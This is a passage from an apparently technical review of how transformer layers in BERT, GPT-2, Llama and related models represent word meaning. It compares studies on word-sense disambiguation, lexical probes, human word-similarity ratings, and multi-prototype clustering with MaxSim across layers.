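In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied this test to each layer of BERT-large and of a 32-layer version of Llama 2, choosing a separate threshold for each layer. As a generative model, Llama 2 can't attend to later words, so it gives "bank" the same vector in "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money".

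To get around this, Liu and colleagues wrote each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy. In "the bank of the river the bank of the river", the second "bank" can attend to the first "river". They also tried a prompt that gave the sentence and asked what the word "means in one word", followed by a colon, and took the vector of the colon. This table gives the best results with standardised and with raw vectors:

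| Model and input | Best layer, standardised | Accuracy (%) | Best layer, raw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, sentence once | 22 | 71.0 | 23 | 67.8 |
| Llama 2, sentence once | 12 | 62.9 | 6 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2, sentence twice | 7 | 68.4 | 8 | 64.6 |
| Llama 2, prompt | 20 | 69.2 | 23 | 68.9 |

Layer 22 is near the top of BERT-large's 24 layers. Llama 2's 32 layers are numbered from 0, so layer 7 is the eighth, a quarter of the way up. Repeating the sentence raised Llama 2's best score by 5.5 points, which suggests that much of its weakness on the single sentence came from missing context rather than from poor representation of word meaning.

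With 1,400 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so BERT-large's lead over the repeated Llama 2 in the table may partly be chance. Standardising the vectors also moves the peak for the single sentence from layer 6 to layer 12. The difference between layer 7 in one model and layer 22 in the other is much larger, and it also holds with raw vectors.

### From the current word to the next

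Liu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the word each model has to predict. They suggest that BERT focuses on the current word at every layer, while Llama 2's lower layers encode the current word's meaning and its upper layers predict the next word.

Two further results fit this account. Liu and colleagues ran the same test on the token just before the target in the repeated sentence, such as the second "the" in the example. Accuracy rose with depth, as expected if the vector of "the" increasingly reflects the coming word "bank". Accuracy also rose with depth for the prompt's colon, which has no word sense of its own but comes just before the model names the meaning of "bank". So Llama 2's upper layers can represent word meaning well, but in the vector of the token from which the model is about to predict it.

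Repetition may exaggerate the decline in the target word's own vector. In the second copy, the model can predict the next word by copying it from the first, which could leave the upper layers with more information about "of" than about "bank". But accuracy also declined in the upper layers when Llama 2 read each sentence once, so repetition can't fully explain the decline.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov proposed an earlier form of this idea in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019). They trained three six-layer transformers on the same data with the same starting weights. One predicted the next word, another filled in masked words as BERT does, and the third translated English into another language. This comparison is more informative than one between BERT and Llama 2, because those two also differ in size, data and much else.

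To measure how much each layer's vectors reveal about the input word, Voita and colleagues took millions of vectors for the 1,000 most frequent words or word pieces and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. If a vector's cluster is a good guide to its word, the layer has preserved the word's identity. They then estimated the mutual information between clusters and words, with these results:

| Training task | Information about the input word, from bottom to top |
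|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Falls steadily |
| Filling in masked words | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translation | Falls slightly |

In the next-word model, information about the upcoming word grew as information about the current one declined. The masked model can recover information about the current word because a token's vector can draw on other tokens. Voita and colleagues describe the masked model's lower layers as encoding context and its top layers as reconstructing the word.

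They checked the result by looking at each vector's nearest neighbours. For a vector of "is", for example, they counted how many of the closest vectors also belonged to "is" and how many belonged to easily confused words such as "are" and "was". The curves had almost the same shape, and the pattern also held for different amounts of data and different starting weights.

The next-word model differs from the other two in both its training task and what its tokens can attend to, so comparing it with them doesn't fully separate the effects of the two. But the masked and translation models both attend to words on either side, and only the masked model lost and then rebuilt word identity, which is good evidence that the training task itself matters.

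### Other models don't follow one rule

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested 21 models and found that the training task alone does not decide which layers represent word meaning most clearly. They found no rule that generative models do so in low layers and masked models in high ones. The researchers used homonyms, words with unrelated meanings such as "bank", and had a language model write ten sentences for each meaning.

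For each layer, they calculated how close a word's vectors were within one meaning and across its two meanings. They measured closeness as 90 degrees minus the angle between the vectors, and corrected both averages for anisotropy. Their disambiguation score is the difference:

score = closeness within a meaning − closeness across meanings

If vectors with the same meaning were 40 degrees apart on average and those with different meanings 60 degrees, the score would be 50 − 30 = 20 before the correction. These are some of the results for English:

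| Model | What a token can attend to | Best layer | Position in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Both sides | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| BERT-large | Both sides | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| RoBERTa-large | Both sides | 21 of 24 | 88% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Both sides | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| GPT-2 | Left side only | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| GPT-2 XL | Left side only | 48 of 48 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left side only | – | Lowest third |

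The Llama result agrees with Liu and colleagues, but GPT-2 XL separated meanings best at its last layer. The three Qwen 2.5 models, which are also generative, separated them best in the lower to middle layers. The best layer also depends on the language. A 12-layer multilingual version of DeBERTa did best at layer 6 for English and layer 11 for Chinese.

The layer that best separates a word's meanings depends on the test, even for one model. BERT-large peaks at layer 15 in Ma and colleagues' results and at layer 22 in Liu and colleagues' results. Ma and colleagues used unrelated meanings and measured the average gap between angles. Liu and colleagues used Word-in-Context, which includes related meanings and is scored by the number of correct answers. The average gap can be large at a layer where many individual pairs still fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

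DeBERTa-v3-large had the highest score, 25.3, compared with 16.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is many times larger. Ma and colleagues conclude that models that use the context on both sides of a word represent homonyms better. But they gave the generative models each sentence only once, so those models often lacked the later words that settle a homonym's meaning.

### Vectors that grow closer while predictions grow apart

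A model may still distinguish between a word's meanings even if their vectors become less separated in the late layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 32B in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They used homonyms and words that have developed additional, related meanings, such as "mouse" for an animal and a computer device.

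In all three models, the vectors for a word's two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. In Qwen, the typical cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) for homonyms was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. The late drop qualifies Ethayarajh's account, in which vectors become more and more specific to their context. The models' next-word predictions for the two uses differed most in these late layers.

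Scott and colleagues then moved a word's vector from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. In the late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words then matched those for the sentence the vector came from. The late vectors therefore still differ in ways that affect prediction, even though cosine shows these differences less clearly. An effect this large is expected, because replacing the last hidden state replaces the prediction.

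These differences may not all come from word sense. One of the pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Both "river" and "deposit money" come after "bank", so the difference between its vectors must come from the words before it. Other pairs, such as a "grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear", have useful clues before the word. Homonyms also differed more than words that had only changed places, like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". That rules out word order as the main cause, but not other differences in the preceding text, because those two sentences contain the same words.

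### Whether word identity fades steadily

The shift from representing the current word to predicting the next suggests that a generative model's hidden states should gradually lose information about the current word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* supports a general decline in this information. It used probes to test whether a word's lexeme (its basic form, such as "walk" for "walked") and inflection (such as past tense or plural) could be recovered from the hidden states of 25 models in six languages.

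In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers and did worse in deeper ones. The drop was steepest in BERT and DeBERTa, while the larger generative models kept more of the information. A simple version of the training-task explanation predicts the opposite pattern. Turkish had the largest drop of the languages tested, from about 95% to 25%. Accuracy on inflection in English stayed between about 90% and 100% at all depths.

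A model may keep inflection because it constrains the words around it, but the two tasks also differ in difficulty, since there are thousands of lexemes and only a few inflections. The probes made most of their errors on rare words. The lexeme probes also had a selectivity near zero, meaning that they did about equally well when each word form had a random label. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes relied on surface form. But the result is also expected from the task itself, because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme. With real or random labels, the task mainly tests whether the probe can recognise the word.

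Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found a less steady decline in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce vectors for comparing texts. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to recover a token's input embedding from its hidden state, then checked whether the vocabulary embedding closest to the probe's output was that token's.

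The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. Accuracy partly recovered in the later layers, then dropped again near the end. Voita and colleagues had found a recovery only in their masked model, but their six-layer networks may be too shallow to show the same stages. *Model Internal Sleuthing* groups different forms of a word together and averages its main curves over several models. Either choice could hide a dip and recovery.

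Word identity can still matter where a linear probe has trouble reading it. Rizwan and colleagues also compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shared many of its words but meant something else. At every depth, the sentence with shared words was sometimes closer to the original than the paraphrase was. These errors were most common around the middle layers, where the probes had the most trouble identifying words, and became less frequent in the upper layers.

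Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the influence of form and meaning more directly. They asked whether two uses of a word with different meanings are more alike than two different words with the same meaning. Their measure is

R = (A − B) / (C − D)

where A is the average cosine for the same word with different meanings, and B is the average for different words with the same meaning. C is for the same word with the same meaning, and D is for different words with different meanings. A positive R means that sharing a form makes two uses more alike than sharing a meaning does.

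In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the twelve layers. It fell more steeply in BERT and ELECTRA than in the generative models, but stayed above zero at every layer of every model tested, from BERT-base to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These cosines come from activations inside the small network in each layer, so they may not match those of the hidden states exactly. In those activations, two unrelated uses of "bank" are more alike on average than two synonyms, even in the last layer.

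## Human ratings of word pairs, with one vector per word

Comparing a word's vectors across contexts shows how much context changes them, but not whether words with similar meanings have similar vectors. To test that, researchers compute the rank correlation ρ between the vectors' cosine similarities and human ratings of word pairs. When they use one vector per word, ρ is highest in the lower layers, which are usually described as encoding form.

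### What the raters judged

| Rating set | Pairs | Kinds of word | Used to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 999 | Nouns, verbs, adjectives | Similarity |
| SimVerb-3500 | 3,500 | Verbs | Similarity |
| WordSim-353, similarity half | Part of 353 | Mixed | Similarity |
| WordSim-353, relatedness half | Part of 353 | Mixed | Relatedness |
| MEN | 3,000 | Mostly concrete words | Relatedness |
| YP-130 | 130 | Verbs | Relatedness |

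For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues recruited 500 people in the United States through an online job marketplace. In the instructions, they explained similarity with synonyms such as "cup" and "mug", and noted that "car" and "tyre" are related but not very similar. About 50 people rated each pair on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.67. Hill and colleagues took 900 of the pairs from a word-association experiment, so the set includes many pairs that are strongly associated but not alike.

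*SimVerb-3500* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2016) provides similarity ratings for verbs, which earlier datasets had neglected. Its pairs use 827 different verbs, according to *Permutation invariant matrix statistics and computational language tasks* (2022).

The raters for MEN judged relatedness by comparing each word pair with 50 others. A pair's score is the number of times they chose it as the more related.

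The instructions for WordSim-353 were ambiguous. They asked for a "similarity score" but defined 0 as totally unrelated and 10 as very closely related, and "movie" and "theater" were rated 7.7. Other researchers later split the set into a subset of similar pairs and a subset of associated but dissimilar pairs, with the unrelated pairs in both, but they kept the old ratings. Hill and colleagues therefore object that a model could do well on the similarity subset just by measuring association, because the highly rated pairs in that subset are all associated and the low-rated ones aren't.

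People would rate "car" and "gasoline" low for similarity but high for relatedness. With one vector per word, a layer has only one cosine for the pair, so a high cosine improves the layer's match with relatedness ratings and worsens its match with similarity ratings.

Static vectors tend to match human ratings of relatedness better than ratings of similarity. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that they score 0.37 to 0.48 on SimLex-999, which rates similarity, and 0.74 to 0.81 on MEN, which rates relatedness. It attributes the gap to the vectors being trained on which words occur together. It is therefore more useful to compare layers on the same set, because a layer that scores higher on MEN than on SimLex-999 doesn't necessarily specialize in relatedness.

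### Objections to rating words out of context

Chronis and Erk review several objections to these ratings. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that people choose which properties to compare so freely that similarity is close to arbitrary. For example, "bishop" resembles "rabbi" as a religious office and "rook" as a chess piece. Ratings can also depend on the other pairs on the page. People judge "black" and "white" to be as different as possible, but rate them as more similar when the pair "black" and "red" appears alongside.

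Hill and colleagues defend having people rate words without sentences. They argue that choosing a list of senses and a sentence for each would add subjective decisions, and that the other word in a pair usually makes the intended sense clear. Raters also agree fairly well. For example, apples and candy are both sweet snacks, but people consistently rate them as dissimilar, with an average similarity of 2.08 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.75.

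However, the other word in a pair acts as context if it makes the sense clear. Raters can read "bishop" as a clergyman in one pair and a chess piece in the next, but a single vector for the word has to represent both senses.

### Turning token vectors into one vector

One method is to give the model the word alone and take its vector, though a single word is an unusual input for a model trained on running text. *One Word Is Not Enough* found that putting the word into a short prompt helped newer embedding models, most of all on SimLex-999. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared vectors for about 80,000 words encoded without context and found that some large models, including LLaMA, gave random pairs higher cosines than older methods did. That alone would not lower ρ, but the large models also weren't always better than the older methods at capturing similarity.

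Another method is to average the word's vectors at one layer over many sentences, which gives a single-prototype embedding.

Ethayarajh instead used the first principal component, the direction in which a word's token vectors vary most. Chronis and Erk cite a score of 0.200 on MEN for this method with BERT, compared with 0.801 for GloVe. The low score would make sense if the software subtracted each word's average vector before finding that component, as it may have done in Ethayarajh's test of static vectors.

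Researchers can also average a word's vectors over several layers, such as layers 0 to 6, whether the word is encoded alone or in sentences.

### Scores by model and layer

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) tested nine versions of five models in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*. They took sentences from English Wikipedia for the 2,005 words in their rating sets. Averaging each word's vectors over these sentences worked clearly better than encoding the word alone.

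The table gives the best ρ for each model, with the best layer in brackets. Layer 0 is the input embedding. The first three columns of scores use 100,000 sentences, or about 50 per word, and the last uses a million.

| Model | Layers | WordSim-353 (whole) | SimVerb-3500 | SimLex-999 | SimLex-999, a million sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | – | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.44 | – |
| GloVe | – | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.37 | – |
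| BERT-base | 12 | 0.70 (1) | 0.35 (3) | 0.50 (3) | 0.51 (3) |
| BERT-large | 24 | 0.72 (6) | 0.37 (9) | 0.50 (1) | 0.52 (15) |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.64 (0) | 0.31 (6) | 0.45 (2) | – |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 0.68 (0) | 0.31 (0) | 0.45 (3) | – |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 0.69 (0) | 0.42 (0) | 0.51 (0) | 0.54 (5) |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 0.66 (6) | 0.38 (0) | 0.50 (0) | 0.53 (18) |
| XLNet | 12 | 0.66 (0) | 0.40 (3) | 0.52 (1) | 0.54 (4) |
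| XLNet | 24 | 0.70 (3) | 0.45 (3) | 0.55 (6) | 0.59 (9) |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 0.72 (1) | 0.32 (1) | 0.51 (0) | 0.51 (0) |

With 100,000 sentences, the best layer is in the bottom quarter of the stack in 25 of the 27 results. RoBERTa-base does best at layer 0 on all three sets, before attention has added anything from the rest of the sentence.

With more sentences, the peak tends to move to a higher layer. On SimLex-999 it moves from layer 1 to layer 15 in BERT-large and from layer 0 to layer 18 in RoBERTa-large. The peak's position therefore depends on the number of sentences as well as the model. However, the best scores rise by only 0.02 and 0.04, so many layers probably score almost equally well.

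### Six languages and five tasks

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, used separate BERT-base models for English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish. They tested the word vectors on five tasks, though not every language on every task:

- matching human similarity ratings of 1,888 word pairs
- solving analogies
- finding a word's translation
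- searching documents in one language with queries in another
- naming the relation between two words, such as synonym or antonym

For translation, they used 5,000 known word pairs to line up the vectors of two languages, then tested the result on 2,000 others.

When they encoded words alone, the average correlation with similarity ratings was 0.561 for the average of the layers up to layer 6 and 0.218 for the top six layers. These averages appear to cover only English and Finnish, because the top-layer tests left out Russian and Chinese, the other two languages with similarity ratings. The same comparison for translation gave 0.432 and 0.230. (A translation score is 1 if the correct word always comes first, and 0.5 if it always comes second.)

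They also tested single layers, this time averaging each word over up to 100 sentences:

| Task | Layer 0 | Best layer | Score at best layer | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, English | 0.503 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.402 | 0.390 |
| Similarity, Finnish | 0.445 | 1 | 0.466 | 0.374 | 0.286 |
| Analogies, English | 0.220 | 2 and 4 | 0.293 | 0.199 | 0.229 |
| Translation, English–German | 0.310 | 3 | 0.400 | 0.311 | 0.287 |
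| Translation, English–Finnish | 0.309 | 4 | 0.369 | 0.279 | 0.192 |
| Translation, German–Finnish | 0.211 | 5 | 0.303 | 0.288 | 0.236 |

Every peak falls between layers 1 and 5, as the peaks for document search do. But the best layer for English similarity scores only 0.01 higher than the input embeddings, so BERT's layers add very little on this test. The gain is much larger for translation.

The English similarity score falls to 0.361 at layer 9 and then recovers slightly. Analogy scores show the same pattern. This resembles the recovery of word identity that Voita and colleagues found in the top layers of their masked language model. The Finnish similarity score, however, keeps falling through the last layer.

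The best average over several layers did better than any single layer. Vulić and colleagues conclude that knowledge about word types is concentrated in the lower layers but spread over several of them.

### Why a single vector favours the lower layers

Context changes a word's vector more in the upper layers, as Ethayarajh found, so an average over sentences blurs most there. Suppose that half the uses of "play" are about sport and half about theatre, and that "drama" has the same vector as the theatrical "play". In this invented example, the uses are close together at a lower layer and far apart at an upper one:

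| | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| "Play" in sport | (4.8, 1.4) | (3, 4) |
| "Play" in theatre, and "drama" | (4.8, −1.4) | (3, −4) |
| Average for "play" | (4.8, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Cosine of that average with "drama" | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The upper layer separates the two meanings better but gives a lower cosine for "play" and "drama". An equal drop for every pair would leave ρ unchanged, but the cosine falls more for words with varied uses than for words with one steady use, so the ranking of the pairs changes.

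Different sets of vectors can have the same average. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Latte-Mix* that two sentences can differ in meaning even when the averages of their word vectors are identical.

Averages also contain sampling error. If a word's token vectors have a total variance of σ² at some layer, the average over n random sentences has an expected squared distance from the true average of

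σ² / n

A layer with four times the variance therefore needs four times as many sentences to reach the same precision. Bommasani and colleagues say this is why the peak moves up with more sentences. Their sampling may add to the effect, because rare words got few sentences and words with none got the vector of the word alone. More sentences reduce both problems, but they don't separate the sporting sense of "play" from the theatrical one.

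Encoding a word alone avoids the blur but puts the upper layers at a different disadvantage. Attention has nothing to draw on except the word's own pieces and the markers that BERT adds to every text. The results of Vulić and colleagues for translation between English and German show how much this matters:

| Vectors | Word alone | Average over up to 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average of layers 0 to 2 | 0.390 | 0.401 |
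| Layer 12 | 0.104 | 0.287 |

Adding sentences barely changes the lowest layers' scores but nearly triples the top layer's. Much of the gap between 0.561 and 0.218 on similarity may therefore come from testing the upper layers on an input that doesn't suit them.

### Whether word meaning sits in the lower layers

The lower layers are a good choice for comparing words by cosine with one vector per word, at least in BERT and models of its generation. Neither study gives layer-by-layer results for newer generative models such as Llama.

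The top layer still contains much of what distinguishes a synonym from an antonym, even for a word encoded without context, though cosine may not detect it. Vulić and colleagues trained a neural network to name the relation between two words from their vectors, instead of comparing cosines. With English words encoded alone, it scored 0.683 using only layer 12 and 0.688 using the average of layers 0 to 2, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. Random vectors scored 0.473.

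These tests also measure only a word's average meaning. A layer can represent "play" well in each sentence and still score badly once researchers merge the word's vectors from all the sentences into one. Bommasani and colleagues leave open whether the merged vectors accurately represent the original model. Chronis and Erk found that the best scores move to the upper layers when each word has several vectors.

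These two studies also cannot show whether similarity and relatedness peak at different depths. Vulić and colleagues used no relatedness ratings, and Bommasani and colleagues used all of WordSim-353, which mixes similar pairs with merely related ones. In the latter study, with 100,000 sentences, the score on SimLex-999 peaks two layers above the score on WordSim-353 in BERT-base but five layers below it in BERT-large.

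## Human ratings of word pairs, with several vectors per word

Chronis and Erk found that averaging all of a word's uses into one vector works best in the lower layers of BERT-base, where context has changed the vectors least. When they kept several vectors per word, one for each cluster of uses, the best layers were in the upper half of the model. Their results are also the main source of the claim that similarity is clearest in the upper middle layers and relatedness in the last layer.

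### Prototypes before BERT

Giving a word several vectors is an older idea than transformers. *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning* (Reisinger and Mooney, 2010) uses the example of "club", which is similar to both "bat" and "association" although those two words are unlike each other. A single vector for "club" can't express this, because if it points in nearly the same direction as the vectors for the other two words, those vectors must also be close to each other.

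They described each occurrence of a word by the words near it, sorted the occurrences into clusters, and averaged each cluster into a vector called a prototype. For "position", one cluster was about jobs, one about location and one about roles in American football. A fourth came from reports on hurricanes, with neighbours such as "winds" and "gust", though few people would call that a separate sense of "position".

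The number of prototypes per word, K, can range from 1, where the word has a single average, to the number of occurrences, where the model keeps every example. Psychologists call the latter an exemplar model. On WordSim-353, using text from Wikipedia, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.53 with one prototype, 0.76 with 20, and 0.60 when all occurrences were compared. The gain depended on how the researchers weighted the neighbouring words. With another common weighting, the correlation was 0.54 with one prototype and 0.56 with 20.

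Reisinger and Mooney also tested whether the prototypes match how people distinguish a word's uses. They used a dataset of human ratings of how similar two uses of the same word are, and compared each rating with the similarity of the matching prototypes. The correlation was 0.04, so prototypes can improve comparisons between words without corresponding to the senses people recognise.

### Building prototypes from BERT

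Chronis and Erk applied the idea to BERT's hidden states. For each word in their rating sets, they:

1. drew up to 100 random sentences containing the word from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English
2. ran the sentences through BERT-base and saved the word's vector at each of the twelve layers
3. sorted the vectors at each layer into K clusters, once for every K from 1 to 10 and once for K = 50
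4. averaged the vectors in each cluster to get the word's K prototypes at that layer

The third step used K-means, a standard clustering method. It starts with K provisional centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. The final centres, or centroids, are the prototypes. With K = 1, the result is the ordinary single-prototype embedding, which serves as a baseline.

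Some words, many of them American words or spellings such as "aluminum" and "colorful", had too few sentences for the larger values of K. The researchers left these words out, but at least 99% of the pairs in every rating set remained.

### MaxSim and AvgSim

Cosine compares two vectors, so comparing two sets of vectors needs an extra rule. Reisinger and Mooney proposed two. MaxSim takes the highest cosine between any prototype of one word and any prototype of the other:

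MaxSim(w, w′) = max cos(πⱼ(w), πₖ(w′)), over all j and k from 1 to K

AvgSim takes the average over all such pairs:

AvgSim(w, w′) = (1 / K²) Σⱼ Σₖ cos(πⱼ(w), πₖ(w′))

Here πⱼ(w) is the jth prototype of the word w, and all the prototypes come from the same layer.

Suppose that "bishop" has one prototype for the clergyman, at (1, 0), and one for the chess piece, at (0, 1). "Rabbi" has two prototypes, both at (1, 0). "Rook" has one for the chess piece, at (0, 1), and one for the bird, at (−1, 0). The average vectors are then (0.5, 0.5) for "bishop", (1, 0) for "rabbi" and (−0.5, 0.5) for "rook", and the three measures give:

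| Word pair | Cosine of the averages | AvgSim | MaxSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| bishop, rabbi | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 |
| bishop, rook | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| rabbi, rook | −0.71 | −0.50 | 0 |

With one average vector per word, "bishop" and "rook" look unrelated because their clergyman and bird senses obscure the chess sense they share. MaxSim finds that shared sense. It also lets a word with several senses, such as "bishop" or "club", be close to two words that are far apart from each other.

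MaxSim can also overstate similarity. In this example, it gives "bishop" and "rook" a score of 1, the same as perfect synonyms, though they are different chess pieces. It also ignores how common each use is, so the score would still be 1 if only two of the 100 sentences with "bishop" were about chess.

AvgSim avoids that problem but can't pick out one use of a word. If every prototype is scaled to length 1, which leaves the cosines unchanged, AvgSim equals the dot product **a** · **b**, where **a** and **b** are the averages of the two words' scaled prototypes. It therefore still reduces each word to one vector. Unlike an ordinary average, it counts small clusters as much as large ones and gives lower scores to words with scattered prototypes.

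Reisinger and Mooney found that the two measures did about equally well with fewer than ten clusters, but MaxSim got worse with more. Chronis and Erk, who used BERT, found that MaxSim did better throughout and reported only its results.

### Too many clusters

More clusters give MaxSim more chances of an accidental match. Two words have 49 pairs of prototypes to compare if each word has seven, and 2,500 if each has 50. Chronis and Erk found that scores rose until K, the number of clusters per word, reached a fairly small value, then declined slightly but steadily. They suggest that a high K creates clusters for rare or unique uses, which make unrelated words look similar.

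The size of the clusters probably matters more than the number of comparisons. Pooling all of a word's prototypes from K = 1 to K = 9 gives 45 prototypes per word and 2,025 comparisons per pair, almost as many as with K = 50, but the pooled set did about as well as the best single K. With 100 sentences, a cluster contains eleven on average when K is 9 and only two when K is 50.

Pooling also removes the need to choose K separately for each rating set, which could make the method look better than it is.

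### The peak for each rating set

Chronis and Erk tested three sets of similarity ratings and three of relatedness ratings, as well as the whole of WordSim-353. They number BERT-base's layers from 0 to 11:

| Rating set | Used to test | Peak layer | Place in the stack | K | ρ at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | Similarity | 8 | Ninth of twelve | 5 | 0.608 |
| SimVerb-3500 | Similarity | 7 | Eighth of twelve | 7 | 0.531 |
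| WordSim-353, similarity half | Similarity | 9 | Tenth of twelve | 8 | 0.826 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness half | Relatedness | 11 | Last | 7 | 0.665 |
| MEN | Relatedness | 11 | Last | 9 | 0.793 |
| YP-130 | Relatedness | 11 | Last | 9 | 0.715 |
| WordSim-353, whole | Both | 11 | Last | 7 | 0.747 |

Every peak is in the upper half of the layers. When Bommasani and colleagues gave each word one vector, BERT-base peaked at layer 3 on SimLex-999, scoring at most 0.51 even with a million sentences. The two studies used different text, but a gain of about 0.10 with far fewer sentences per word suggests that averaging had hidden much of what the upper layers contain.

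Static vectors such as GloVe remain competitive on some tests. The following table gives BERT's scores with pooled prototypes, from layer 7 for similarity and layer 11 for relatedness, alongside the best scores Chronis and Erk collected for static vectors:

| Rating set | BERT, several vectors | Best static vectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.605 | 0.563 | +0.042 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.528 | 0.364 | +0.164 |
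| WordSim-353, similarity half | 0.807 | 0.795 | +0.012 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness half | 0.653 | 0.681 | −0.028 |
| MEN | 0.781 | 0.801 | −0.020 |
| YP-130 | 0.711 | 0.535 | +0.176 |

The only large gains are on SimVerb-3500 and YP-130, the two sets that contain only verbs. On the other two relatedness sets, the best static vectors do slightly better than BERT. The static scores come from other papers, whose models were trained on different text. Chronis and Erk left testing whether the gains are statistically significant to future work.

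### Why clustering helps the upper layers

On MEN, clustering made almost no difference at layers 0 and 1, the lowest two of the twelve. It lowered the scores from layer 2 to layer 7 and raised them considerably from layer 8 onward.

The invented vectors for "play" and "drama" in the previous section show why the upper layers gain most. With a separate prototype for each use of "play", MaxSim would be 1 at both layers. Averaging had lowered the cosine to 0.60 at the upper layer and 0.96 at the lower one, so the gains would be 0.40 and 0.04.

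That doesn't explain why clustering does harm in between. The clusters there may often reflect something other than meaning. Splitting 100 sentences into several groups also makes each average less precise, so MaxSim may pick a pair of prototypes that are close only by chance.

Clusters can form around properties that have little to do with meaning. *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) reports that clusters from BERT's first layer followed the written form of the word almost exclusively, with an agreement of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Chronis and Erk collected only one form of each word, so differences such as singular versus plural can't have shaped their clusters, but other surface features of the sentences may have.

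### Which uses MaxSim selects

At layer 8, the ninth of twelve, three clusters for "river" separate the natural feature from names such as "River Doon" and from compounds such as "river dolphin". The clusters for "stream" separate the natural feature from channels such as "blood stream" and from phrases such as "a stream of grain". MaxSim selects the natural-feature cluster for each word, which is probably the sense people have in mind when they compare the two.

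In SimLex-999, people rated the similarity of "cat" and "lion" at 6.75 out of 10 on average. At layer 8, the single-vector model predicted 5.79, and the model with seven prototypes per word predicted 6.33.

The seven clusters for "lion" include wild animals, heraldic lions, pubs called the Red Lion, people's names and the idiom "the lion's share". The version of BERT in this experiment converts all text to lower case, so "Lion" in a pub's name and "lion" the animal enter the model as the same word. MaxSim selected a cluster of lions that interact with humans, many of them tame. For "cat", it selected a loose cluster in which cats often appear alongside other animals, rather than the pets.

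Chronis and Erk suggest that these clusters give less weight to the domesticity of cats and the wildness of lions, which set the two species apart. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and they acknowledge that the "cat" cluster has no obvious interpretation. Leaving out the pubs and idioms might have improved the prediction just as much. MaxSim also tends to raise the scores of dissimilar pairs, so a better prediction for one similar pair is weak evidence that it selects the right clusters.

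K-means put outliers in some of the other "cat" clusters. One has a single published example, about a circus act, and another contains the word "Cat" as a whole sentence. A third has the example "you are likely to cat more grams of fibre". Chronis and Erk interpret this "cat" as a colloquial verb meaning "obtain", but it looks more like a scanning error for "eat". Such clusters are useful if they keep odd sentences out of the other prototypes, but harmful if MaxSim selects them.

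Clusters don't necessarily correspond to dictionary senses, because the method gives every word the same number of prototypes, whether it has one sense or ten. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) tested methods for discovering senses on a collection that keeps the natural mix of ambiguous and unambiguous words. Without help from a dictionary, none of the methods did better than assuming that each word has one sense. Rating word pairs is easier, because a cluster only has to capture something that two words share.

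### Concrete and abstract words

Chronis and Erk also asked whether abstract words vary more with context than concrete ones. They used the 1,028 different words in SimLex-999, which already had human concreteness ratings. At each layer, they clustered each word's vectors, calculated the average cosine distance between vectors within each cluster, and averaged the results across clusters. They correlated this spread with the concreteness ratings.

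The sign of the correlation changed with depth. Up to about layer 5 of the twelve layers (numbered 0 to 11), the vectors of concrete words were more spread out than those of abstract words. From layer 7 to the last layer, the vectors of abstract words were more spread out. The strongest correlation, with nine clusters per word, was −0.264 at layer 9.

A correlation of that size accounts for only about 7% of the variation in rank. SimLex-999 also mixes nouns, verbs and adjectives, which tend to differ in concreteness, so part of the effect could come from word class. Chronis and Erk couldn't explain why the sign changes.

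If the result holds, depth also affects which words change most with context, and averaging a word's upper-layer vectors into one should lose more detail for abstract words than for concrete ones.

### Layer 7 for similarity, layer 11 for relatedness

The paper's main claim is that layer 7 approximates similarity and layer 11, the last, approximates relatedness. The evidence is more consistent for layer 11, where all three relatedness sets peak even though they come from different raters and cover different kinds of words. SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, whose raters were explicitly told to judge similarity, peak at layers 8 and 7.

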